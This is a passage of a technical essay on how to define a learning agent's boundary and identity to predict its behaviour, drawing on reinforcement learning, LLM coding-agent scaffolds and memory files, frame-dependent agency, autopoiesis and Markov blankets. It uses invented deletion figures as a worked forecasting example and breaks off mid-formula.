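# How to define a learning agent's boundaries and identity in order to predict its behaviour

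## The parts of a learning agent and what it takes to predict one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts in response. A thermostat is a minimal example, while chess programs and warehouse robots are fuller ones. A learning agent changes how it chooses actions as it gains experience. Many current agents are programs built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Ordinary software around the model lets it read files, run commands and work through a programming job with many steps.

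Predicting what a learning agent will do requires deciding what counts as part of the agent. Its behaviour depends on more than its neural network. The same network behaves differently under different instructions, and notes saved last week can change what it does today. A boundary sorts the variables of a system into those that belong to the agent and those that belong to its environment. Some boundaries allow much better predictions than others.

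### The agent-environment loop

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step t, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and faces a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The interaction produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action. Learning is change in the policy, normally toward more reward.

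*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) pares this down further. A history is a sequence of actions and observations. The environment is a function that takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. The agent is a function that takes a history and gives probabilities for the next action:

λ : H → Δ(A)

Here H is the set of possible histories and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. On this definition an agent and a policy are the same thing. The definition also covers learning agents, which are functions that respond differently to the same situation after a longer history. An observer who knew λ and the whole history could predict the next action as well as possible. In practice the observer has to rely on a summary of the history that keeps whatever is relevant to the next action. In a real system that summary is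 stored physically, in a network's parameters or in a file on a disk.

Sutton and Barto's chapter also treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as environment, and so does the computation of its reward, even if that computation runs inside the robot's body. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, and the chapter lets designers draw it in different places for different purposes. This rule works well for an engineer setting up a learning task but is a less certain guide for someone forecasting a finished system. A coding agent usually cannot change its operator's standing instructions, so they count as environment under this rule, but a forecast made without knowing them will often be poor.

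### What a language-model agent consists of

A training process first runs the network on examples or tasks, scores the outputs and adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, so that better-scoring outputs become more likely. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, although some experimental systems, such as the self-improving agent in *SIA* (2026), keep updating them. Training affects later outputs only through the weights it produced. Statisticians would say that the weights screen off the training process from the outputs, meaning that once an observer knows the weights, the training process gives no further information about the outputs. This holds only in principle, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour by inspecting billions of numbers, so knowing what it was trained on still helps.

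Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. The weights and the input determine them, so in principle they too add nothing for a predictor who already knows both. They can still help an observer with access to the machine, who can read them before the output appears.

The context is the text and other input that the model can read when it produces its next output. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines it strictly as the sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that goes into one run of the model. Each model has a context window, a hard limit on the length of that sequence. A model's reasoning often gets worse well before the context reaches that limit, an effect researchers call context rot.

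These pieces are enough to describe a single model call:

output = f(weights, context, random draw)

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same context should give the same output.

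Even at temperature zero, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause lay outside the conversation. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order affects how the results are rounded. When the team used routines that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the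 processors also matter, and that in models that reason at length, a tiny rounding difference early on can grow into a different chain of thought and a different answer. An observer who cannot see the server's load has little choice but to treat all this variation as part of the random draw.

A call leaves no trace in the weights. If anything is to carry over to the next call, something outside the model has to keep it and put it back into the context. Over longer periods this is the job of a memory store, meaning records kept outside the model that can return to its context later. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, writes the choice of an action as

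aₜ ~ π_θ(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), with mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

Here θ is the weights, I is the standing instructions, oₜ is the current observation, M is the whole memory store, and mₜ is the part of M retrieved at step t. The difference between M and mₜ matters for prediction because a note that isn't retrieved has no effect on the action.

A commercial example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session starts with a fresh context, into which the program loads instruction files that people write and notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. The program supplies both as context but does not enforce them. To rule out an action regardless of the model's output, a developer needs separate code that blocks it.

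The program that does the loading is called the scaffold, or harness. It is ordinary software that assembles the context, runs the tool calls and repeats the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold builds a list containing the permission rules, any instructions from the developer and the user, the current directory and finally the user's request. It sends this list to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the request and its result to the list, and sends the whole list back. Each call to the model is stateless, so the server doesn't need to store any of the conversation between calls. When the list grows too long,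 the scaffold replaces it with a shorter one. Part of the shorter list is encrypted, so even the person running the agent cannot read the entire context.

*Phronix* (2026) attributes an agent's capability to the model, its actions to the tools and its continuity to the memory, while the harness controls what the model sees at each step. The harness can therefore determine whether a rule has any effect. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same project rules under two file names. The agent followed a rule about JavaScript headers in all four runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md, but in none when it was named AGENTS.md, because the harness never loaded that file. Anthropic says that versions of Claude Code from 2.1.277 on can load AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, so the result may not hold for them.

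Tools let the agent do something other than write. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can start using a new tool from a description in its prompt. Whatever the tool is, the model usually gets back only text, which another language model may have written, as happens with a sub-agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes helpers with their own context, instructions, tools and permissions, and sometimes a different model, that carry out a side task and return only a summary. Two of the built-in ones start without the project's instruction files, so a warning in those files can shape what the main agent does without reaching these helpers.

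Engineers disagree on how much of this assembly to call the agent. Bolin calls the scaffold the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and its scaffold together the "brain" and the tools the "hands".

### A running example

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its software, and every run begins with the same request to tidy up the project. The system is invented, but each part has a counterpart in the products above.

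| Part | In the example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Finished before the company bought the agent | The developer, with a new model |
| Weights | Identical in every run | Nothing, during use |
| Activations | New in each model call | Every new token |
| Context | The request, the loaded notes, the commands and results so far | Every step of the loop |
| Memory store | One text file of notes | The agent, or anyone with access to the project |
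| Scaffold | A program that loads the notes, runs commands and repeats | A software update |
| Tool | A test runner, which reports whether the code still works | A new version; its reports also change with the code |
| Sub-agent | A second model with its own context, which searches for unused files | Its instructions and the files it reads |

In half of the runs, the memory file contains a note that disk space is short and old files are safe to remove. The agent deletes old files in 30% of the runs with the note and in 2% of the runs without it. These figures are invented too.

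### Boundary and identity

The boundary determines what belongs to the agent at one moment, such as whether the memory file is part of it when a run starts at ten in the morning. We also need a rule of identity for deciding whether two parts, actions or moments belong to the same agent. We would use this rule to decide whether the agent at three in the afternoon, after a programmer has edited the file, is still the one that ran in the morning, and whether a second copy of the same model on another machine is the same agent.

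Rules of identity are easy to write down but hard to choose between. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, hold that a language model has no natural, unique self-boundary, and they list five things that "I" could refer to when a model uses the word. If it refers to the weights, anything running exactly those weights is the same individual. If it refers to an instance, meaning one running use of the model with its own context, a second process that replays the identical context is a different individual. The other candidates are the model's family of versions, its goal and its preferences. The choice of rule determines how an event affects the individual. Deleting every copy of one set of weights ends the individual under the weights rule, shrinks it under the family rule, and has no effect on it under the goal rule as long as some system still pursues the goal.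 *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites other experiments with six framings, including a character and a complete scaffolded system. Hao and Ho stipulated their rules in order to train models on them, so their list offers possible definitions rather than findings about what models are.

Forecasters predict an agent's behaviour from records of its past runs, so how they define the agent's identity determines which records they use. A forecaster who treats every run of the same weights as the same agent will pool the runs that had the disk-space note with those that didn't. A forecaster who also requires the same notes will keep the two groups separate.

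The managed agents that Anthropic describes are a clearer case. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy starts, fetches the session log and resumes from the last event. The process is new, so under a strict instance rule it would be a different agent. But a forecaster can ignore the crash as long as the log restores everything the next action depends on. It is harder to say how far this reasoning extends to copies that run side by side, a question that comes up again under actions from the same AI.

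### When a boundary is sufficient for prediction

All the proposals in the following sections face one standard. A boundary is sufficient for prediction if, given the state inside it and the current input, nothing else improves the forecast of the next action. In symbols, let S be the state of everything inside the boundary, X the input that arrives at this step, and A the next action. The boundary is sufficient if

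P(A | S, X, Z) = P(A | S, X)

for every other variable Z that an observer could know before the action. The random draw that picks the tokens does not count as such a variable; if it did, only a boundary that contained the dice would ever pass. The equation says that S and X together screen off the rest of the world from the next action. Markov blankets, sets of variables that screen off the inside of a system from everything outside it, build a definition of the boundary itself out of the same idea.

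The invented numbers illustrate how leaving out part of the agent makes a forecast less accurate. Suppose two observers forecast whether a deletion will occur as a run begins, before the scaffold has loaded the notes. One leaves the memory file outside the agent's boundary and ignores it. This observer can only average over the two kinds of run, which gives a deletion probability of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. The other includes the file, looks for the note, and forecasts 2% or 30% depending on whether the note is there.

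Information theory puts a number on the uncertainty that remains. For an event of probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is zero for a certainty and one for a fair coin toss. The observer who ignores the memory faces H(0.16), or 0.63 bits, in every run. The observer who includes it faces H(0.02) = 0.14 bits without the note and H(0.30) = 0.88 bits with it, which averages to 0.51. Including the file is worth about 0.12 bits per run. Notice that in half of the runs the better-informed observer is the less certain of the two, and rightly so.

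Even an average of 0.12 bits may affect large decisions. If the company accepts at most a 5% risk of losing old files, it would stop every run if it used the 16% forecast, but only the runs with the note if it used the better forecasts.

Once the scaffold has loaded the file, the note is part of the context, so an observer who knows the weights, the scaffold and the context can't predict the next action any better by opening the file. The file matters again for predicting tomorrow's run, which starts with a fresh context. A boundary that leaves out the file can therefore be enough to predict the next step but not the next day, so a forecaster has to say how far ahead the forecast reaches.

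In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) include the longer horizon in their definition of an agent's state. They treat an agent as a channel that turns observations into actions. Two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future actions under every possible sequence of future observations, and each class of equivalent histories is one state of the agent. These states contain exactly the information about the past needed to predict the agent's future actions, and they are defined without reference to weights or files. This makes them a useful ideal, but nobody can compute them for a large language model because it has far too many possible histories to compare.

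The standard concerns only forecasting, not causes. Perhaps the disk-space note appears mostly in projects full of junk, and the junk leads to the deletions. The note would then still improve a forecast, but removing it might change nothing. To find out, someone would have to intervene by setting the note from outside and watching what happens.

### Why not include everything

A sufficient boundary stays sufficient if we add more to it. The equation still holds if the boundary includes the whole company, its power supply and the weather. Sufficiency alone therefore doesn't determine how much to include, so we also need a preference for small boundaries.

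Computational mechanics is a theory of how to model processes from their observed behaviour. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions. They prove that these groups, which they call causal states, are the unique smallest representation that still predicts as well as possible. *What Is a Macrostate?* puts the result in terms of partitions, or ways of sorting pasts into groups. Apart from cases of probability zero, any other partition that predicts equally well only splits the causal states more finely, which adds detail without improving prediction.

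Irrelevant detail also makes prediction harder when records are limited. If the observer has 1,000 past runs of the coding agent, 500 with the note and 500 without, that is enough to estimate the rates of 2% and 30% fairly well. Adding ten irrelevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether the run fell on a weekday, creates 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 possible groups. Most groups then contain one run or none, which is too few to estimate a rate.

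If a forecaster draws the boundary very widely, the resulting model may predict something other than what the forecaster wanted to know. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish a model of the agent from a joint model of the agent and its environment. The joint model has no input and describes what the coupled pair does when left to run. It can forecast that course very well but can't predict what the agent would do if the user typed something else, because that never occurs in the coupled process. Likewise, if the coding agent's boundary includes the user, the request is no longer an input that the forecaster can vary.

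Their worked example shows how little a forecaster may need to know. One action tosses a hidden coin, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the coin. A complete model of this environment needs infinitely many states, because the longer the coin is left alone, the more readings accumulate and the more degrees of belief about the coin are possible. The agent is a simple controller with three internal modes, which tosses the coin, leaves it alone once or twice, and tosses it again. To predict the agent's actions from the readings it receives, an observer needs to know which mode it is in but doesn't need to track the coin.

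Exact sufficiency is often not worth the work it takes. Shalizi and Crutchfield, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, note that simplicity and accuracy usually trade off, and that a good pattern removes a lot of complexity while losing little accuracy. In the running example, the 0.12 bits come from one line in one text file, which is easy to check. Predicting which of two near-identical wordings the model will produce would mean tracking the load on the server, which is far more work, and the wording would seldom affect whether old files survive.

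## How moving the line between agent and environment changes the measurements

Programs that learn to play video games from the picture on the screen usually shrink the picture first. An engineer can count the shrinking step as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small pictures, or as part of the agent, which then receives full-size ones. The program runs identically either way. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) worked out which standard quantities for describing a learner stay the same when only the line between agent and environment moves, and found that many of them change.

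### One learner, two guarantees

A value function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a given starting point, with later rewards counting for less. Q^π(s, a) is that total when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows policy π. The optimal value function, Q*, is the value function of the best possible policy. An agent that knew Q* could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value.

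Moving the line changes Q* because it changes what counts as a state. Suppose two full-size screens differ only in one pixel, which shows whether an enemy is about to fire, and that pixel vanishes when the picture is shrunk. If the agent shrinks the picture, the two screens are separate states, each with its own values. If the environment shrinks it first, they become a single state, with one set of values for both situations.

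A learner doesn't know Q*, so it searches a limited set of candidate functions, F, such as all the functions one neural network could compute with different weights. Proofs that a learning method works commonly assume realizability, which means that Q* is in F. Since Q* depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn, this assumption can hold under one description of a problem and fail under another.

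Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a task in which every episode lasts one step: the learner sees a context, acts and receives a reward. Two contexts, A and B, are equally likely. The reward for the only action is 1 in A and 0 in B. F contains a single function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts. With two contexts, Q*(A) = 1 and Q*(B) = 0, which F does not contain, so realizability fails. But because the function gives A and B the same value, we can equally well describe the problem as having one context, in which the reward is 1 or 0 at random. Q* is then 0.5, which F does contain, so realizability holds.

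The standard guarantee for such a learner is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v is the learned policy's average reward, and v* is the best achievable average. C reflects how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 here because there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, which Jiang sets to zero. ε_approx is the average squared gap between Q* and the closest function in F. With one context the gap is zero, and the guarantee is 0.5. With two contexts the prediction is off by 0.5 each time, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. No reward in this problem is below zero, so a guarantee of −0.5 is worthless. The learner earns 0.5 on average under either description, because it has only one action.

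Jiang's remedy is to state the assumptions and the guarantee so that they refer to states only through the learner's own functions, averaged over data that could naturally arise. For any data point, f(s, a) is the same number wherever the line is drawn, so an analysis that uses only such numbers cannot change when the line moves. Jiang replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that F contains a function f* whose predictions match the rewards on average, for every distribution of data that the learner's possible policies could produce. This function needn't be right in each state, so the function that predicts 0.5 satisfies the assumption. The new guarantee compares the learner with the policy derived from f*, and its value is 0.5 under both descriptions.

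Another of Jiang's examples shows that a correct average is not enough. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts, and F contains one function that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and another that predicts 0.6 in both. The first function has the right average, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second. A learner that minimises squared error therefore picks the second. To ensure that fitting finds f*, Jiang also requires that any other function's squared error exceed that of f* by the average squared distance between the two functions. Jiang admits that the general recipe is not fully rigorous, and sees no need to abandon proofs that depend on the boundary, since they are easier to work with.

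### What moves and what stays

Jiang lists value functions, the optimal policy and the best achievable reward among the quantities that depend on where the line is drawn. The expected return of a fixed policy from a given starting distribution does not depend on it. Anyone can estimate that return by running the policy many times and averaging the rewards, without deciding where the agent ends. Simple counts of behaviour don't depend on the line either. If a coding agent deletes old files in 160 of 1,000 runs, the count is 160 whether its memory file is treated as part of the agent or part of the project.

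Forecasts that assume an agent acts optimally are less reliable. In Jiang's most extreme case, an expert demonstrates a task to a learner. The task ends in one of two states, each with a different winning action. The expert can tell the states apart and wins whatever its earlier moves, so it can make them at random. The learner can't tell the states apart, and its chance of winning depends on those earlier moves. Flawless demonstrations may therefore teach it nothing. Similarly, an observer who assumes an agent has information that never reaches it can mispredict what the agent does, even when the agent does as well as it can. In Zhang and colleagues' test, for example, Claude Code didn't have the project's rules because the harness never loaded the file containing them.

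Ordinary records may not reveal which description of a system is right. If there are far more possible contexts than records, hardly any context occurs twice, so a reward that is fully determined by the context looks random. Returning the system to exactly the same state would settle the question, but what counts as the same state also depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. If experimenters copy a game's entire memory, including its random number generator, the same moves always produce the same result, but if they only replay the earlier observations and actions, the result can vary. Rerunning a coding agent involves the same choice, because replaying the transcript restores the context but not the load on the server.

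The line may also move over time for a single agent. Sutton and Barto draw it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, which can expand. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent comes to control and understand more of its surroundings.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from value functions to agency itself, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Their four conditions for agency, taken largely from *Defining Agency* by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), are that the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition requires first making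 a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person acts and observes with. Someone using it to feel the way through a dark room senses the floor at its tip, while someone inspecting the stick treats it as an object. They also cite a 2020 essay by Anna Harutyunyan, a co-author, for the point that the boundary could plausibly include or exclude the stick.

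Whether a system is the source of its actions generally depends on which variables an analyst includes in the causal model. Extreme cases are easy to judge. A bird is the source of its wing flaps, but a wall is not the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it over.

Goals are too easy to attribute to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves just like one with the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a common candidate is whether describing the system by its goals is useful.

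Whether an agent is adaptive depends on which changes count. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the same input must eventually lead to a different action. For a coding agent, the answer also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose someone adds a note to the agent's memory file and the agent starts deleting old files. An observer who treats the memory file as part of the environment sees a fixed agent responding to new input, while one who treats it as part of the agent sees a change in the agent itself.

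Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they state that they offer neither a precise definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. Their examples make a good case that judgments about agency depend on prior choices, but a weaker case that these choices are arbitrary, because two choices can both be plausible without being equally good. Physicists also have rules for converting a speed measured in one frame into the speed measured in another, and the argument includes no such rules for agency. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) goes part of the way toward a formal treatment. Its definition of an agent lists the choices explicitly, including what counts as outside and what period to consider, and it compares systems only when those choices match.

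### Systems that make their own boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues, whose conditions the argument uses, hold nearly the opposite view of boundaries. They work in the enactive tradition, which treats agency and cognition as activities by which a system keeps itself going. In their account, an agent must define its own individuality, and a line an observer draws for convenience doesn't count. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If all agents got their boundaries this way, each observer, being an agent too, would need another observer to draw its boundary, and the explanation would never end.

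A living cell makes its own boundary. Its metabolism produces the membrane, which holds in the chemicals that the metabolism needs. Biologists call this autopoiesis, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) contrasts living cells with clocks, robots and computers, whose parts an external agent makes and organises. Barandiaran and colleagues turn the idea into a test that doesn't mention cells. They define a system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. Sugar in the surrounding water affects a bacterium but doesn't depend on it, so the sugar belongs to the environment. To be an agent, the system must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep the network going, as a bacterium does when it swims toward sugar.

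Abel and colleagues make a claim about measurement, which is compatible with a bacterium repairing its membrane whether or not anyone measures it. The regress is therefore a weaker objection to them than it first seems, though it would refute someone who thought that nothing is an individual until an observer picks it out. An observer applying the test also still has to decide some things, such as what counts as one process. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers often choose whether to treat something as a coupling between variables or as a change in a parameter, and that choice affects whether a system counts as the source of its activity. They leave open whether an agent includes its tools or the surroundings that keep depending on it, which are also the hard cases for software agents.

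Other researchers think that self-maintenance is too weak a standard. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that flames and hurricanes also persist and recover. They care about where a system's norms come from. A user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, while an organism's parts have functions because they help to maintain the organism. The objection is a little unfair to the 2009 definition, which also requires active regulation, and a flame doesn't seem to regulate anything.

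### Whether the idea carries over to software

The definition doesn't require life, and at least one simple software pattern seems to produce its own boundary. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules about neighbouring squares. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that rebuilds itself every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* treats it as a model of a self-producing individual and aims to characterise every interaction it can have. Beer and colleagues derive the conditions under which a glider survives from the network of processes that makes it up, without imposing a limit from outside.

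Language models do much worse. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the 2009 conditions to them and find that individuality fails, because a model is not produced by its own activity or even changed by it. They also find it hard to say whether the system is the input as the network transforms it, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. Their detailed case is GPT-3, but they also discuss the memory, planning and tools that developers add to make agents. They grant that these additions make the system more of a source of its own activity, though not a genuine agent.

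One of their reasons is weaker for a coding agent with a memory file, because what the agent writes today can change what it does tomorrow. The agent still fails the test of running down in isolation, because its weights and memory file would stay unchanged on a disk for years. The running loop comes closer, because the scaffold waits for the model's output and the model produces nothing until the scaffold calls it. But the agent's actions serve the user's task rather than the loop, and finishing the task ends the loop, whereas swimming well helps a bacterium stay alive.

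Some developers are trying to close this gap. *OpenLife* (2026) studies language-model agents under the principle that an agent should contribute to its own continued existence. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies the 2009 conditions to a software agent on a blockchain, but addresses the requirement for self-generated norms only through an economic precondition. If an agent had to earn money to pay for its computing, its ability to keep running would depend partly on its bank balance, so a forecaster would want to know that balance.

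For most current agents, however, self-production is the wrong test for a forecaster to use. The disk-space note in the running example would fail it, since the file needs no upkeep from the agent, yet the note raises the rate of deletions from 2% to 30%. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) suggests why objects like this note matter. Standard theory places all the necessary information either in the environment or in the agent, while people and animals constantly arrange their surroundings so that they can act well, for example by tidying a desk before starting work. An agent that writes notes for its next session does something similar. The paper proposes a new principle, coherence between agent and environment, to explain such behaviour, but it leaves most of the mathematics for later, so forecasters can't yet use the principle to decide where to draw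 the line.

### Choosing the line by what it predicts

Abel and colleagues mention that one could choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power, but they don't develop the idea. It gives an answer only once we specify what we want to predict or explain. In Jiang's bandit, a learner whose functions treat A and B alike would choose in the same way in both contexts even if it had several actions, so someone predicting its actions can ignore the context. Someone predicting its reward can't, because knowing the context reduces the uncertainty about the reward from one bit to zero.

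The answer also depends on what the observer can find out. The program behaves the same way whichever picture the observer sees, but someone who sees only the full-size game screen needs to know that the program shrinks it. Otherwise, they may expect the program to react to details it never receives. An observer who sees the small picture can ignore this step.

The line can matter even when neither observer can see what is inside it. Suppose two people forecast the coding agent's deletions on one project. Both know that half of all such projects have the disk-space note, but neither can open the file. One counts the file as part of the agent and assumes that it stays the same between runs. The other leaves it out and treats every run as a fresh 16% chance. Both forecast 16% for the first run. If the agent then deletes old files, the person who included the file can work out that the note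 is probably there:

P(note | deletion) = (0.5 × 0.30) / 0.16 ≈ 0.94

That person's forecast for the second run rises to 0.94 × 30% + 0.06 × 2%, or about 28%. If the first run had had no deletion, it would have fallen to about 14%. The other person forecasts 16% whatever happens in the first run. The advantage depends on the file staying the same, so if a programmer may have edited it overnight, the first run is weaker evidence about the second.

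## Markov blankets as agent boundaries

A boundary is sufficient for prediction when information from outside it would not improve the forecast. Some researchers use nearly the same property to define where a system ends. They rely on the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s for reasoning with networks of uncertain facts.

### Pearl's blanket

Two variables x and y are conditionally independent given a third, b, if

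P(x, y | b) = P(x | b) P(y | b)

In other words, b screens off x from y. With many variables, it helps to draw a graph in which each arrow is a direct influence. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, draw one for the knee-jerk reflex:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← brain's command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → leg movement ← someone else's kick

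The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables that directly influence it), its children (the variables it directly influences) and the other parents of its children. The brain's command has the patient's intention as its parent, the spinal neurons as its child and the hammer as that child's other parent. An observer who knows all three learns nothing more about the command from the rest of the graph.

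The hammer belongs in the blanket even though it has no effect on the brain's command, because once we know about an effect, its possible causes carry information about each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hammer strikes 10% of the time, the brain independently commands a kick 10% of the time, and the neurons fire whenever either happens. The neurons then fire 19% of the time. If they have fired, the probability of a command is 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%. If we also know that the hammer didn't strike, the probability rises to 100%, and if we know that it did, the probability falls back to 10%.

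A forecaster can rarely observe a variable's whole Markov blanket, because the blanket includes effects that haven't happened yet. The variable's parents are enough to predict it from what came before.

### From a graph to a cell membrane

In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the blanket a physical meaning. He argues that if forces act only over short distances, distant parts of a system can't influence each other directly, and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. A cell membrane, for example, separates the inside of a cell from its surroundings. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences directly, and active states, which it doesn't influence directly. Influence runs in a circle, from the outside to the sensory states, then to the inside, then to the active states and back to the outside.

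He also assumes that the system's long-run averages approach fixed values. From this he concludes that the inside will appear to infer what is happening outside, and that the system will appear to act to preserve itself. This argument is part of the free energy principle, named after a statistical quantity that is never smaller than the surprise of a system's observations.

Friston's demonstration is a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles, each with a position and a chemical state. After 2,048 simulated seconds, he drew a graph of which particles had interacted during the last 256 seconds. He labelled the eight most interconnected particles as internal and computed their blanket, which surrounded them much as a membrane would. The internal particles' activity also predicted movement outside the blanket. For 5 of the 82 external particles, the statistical link was stronger than any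 in a control that ran the external record backwards. When he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours chemically, the structure fell apart.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that the membrane comes partly from choices Friston made beforehand. He fixed the number of internal particles at eight, and he gave no reason for building the graph from chemical influences while ignoring mechanical forces. Nobody can compute a blanket without first choosing what is inside it. In the knee-jerk graph, if we choose the brain's command as the inside, the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. In a more detailed graph, with a tendon between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon would take the hammer's place in the boundary.

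"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" also argues more broadly that writers on the free energy principle confuse their models with the systems being modelled. It distinguishes a "Pearl blanket", which is a feature of a scientist's model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, and argues that the mathematics of the first doesn't establish the second. A forecaster can accept this and keep using blankets, because a forecast needs only a good model. But the criticism does weaken the hope that blankets can show where an agent ends without anyone making a modelling choice. Friston himself grants that a system can have many blankets, since an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells.

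### Problems with the mathematics

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, find two definitions of a Markov blanket in this literature. Under one, the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket. Under the other, the inside and the outside are statistically independent given the blanket's current state, once the system has reached its long-run distribution. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

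A system can meet the first definition and fail the second. Suppose a user gave an agent a password yesterday, in a chat window that is now blank. The user remembers the password and the agent has it in its notes. The user and the agent affect each other only through the window, but they still share information that the window's current contents don't reveal.

Biehl and colleagues show that Friston's central lemma, taken at face value, is false even for systems that satisfy both definitions. Friston's proof that the inside appears to infer the outside therefore fails, although they leave open whether someone could repair it.

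Defenders of the principle now often use the blanket's whole history instead of its current state. Beck and Ramstead (2025) argue in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that this approach answers several of the objections because it doesn't depend on a long-run distribution. In the password example, the full chat log would screen off the user from the agent. But the history reliably separates the two sides only if each part of the blanket takes its input from one side. A variable that both sides change is a common effect, like the spinal neurons, so knowing its history can create a dependence between the two sides.

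*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) questioned how widely the principle applies. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that its steady-state version covers only objects that interact weakly or sparsely with their surroundings. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) calls the 2021 critique detailed and rigorous, but argues that it misinterprets the relation between surprise and free energy. This reply addresses the claim about inference more than the question of how common blankets are.

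The steady-state version fits a learning agent badly. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so its long-run averages may never settle. A coding agent also exchanges text with its files and tools at almost every step, so its interaction with them is not weak.

### Boundaries that leak

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), proposes a version that requires neither a steady state nor a perfect seal. He divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts:

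- V, the viscera, or inside
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mostly controls
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls
- E, the environment

He then measures how much information crosses without going through the proper channel:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

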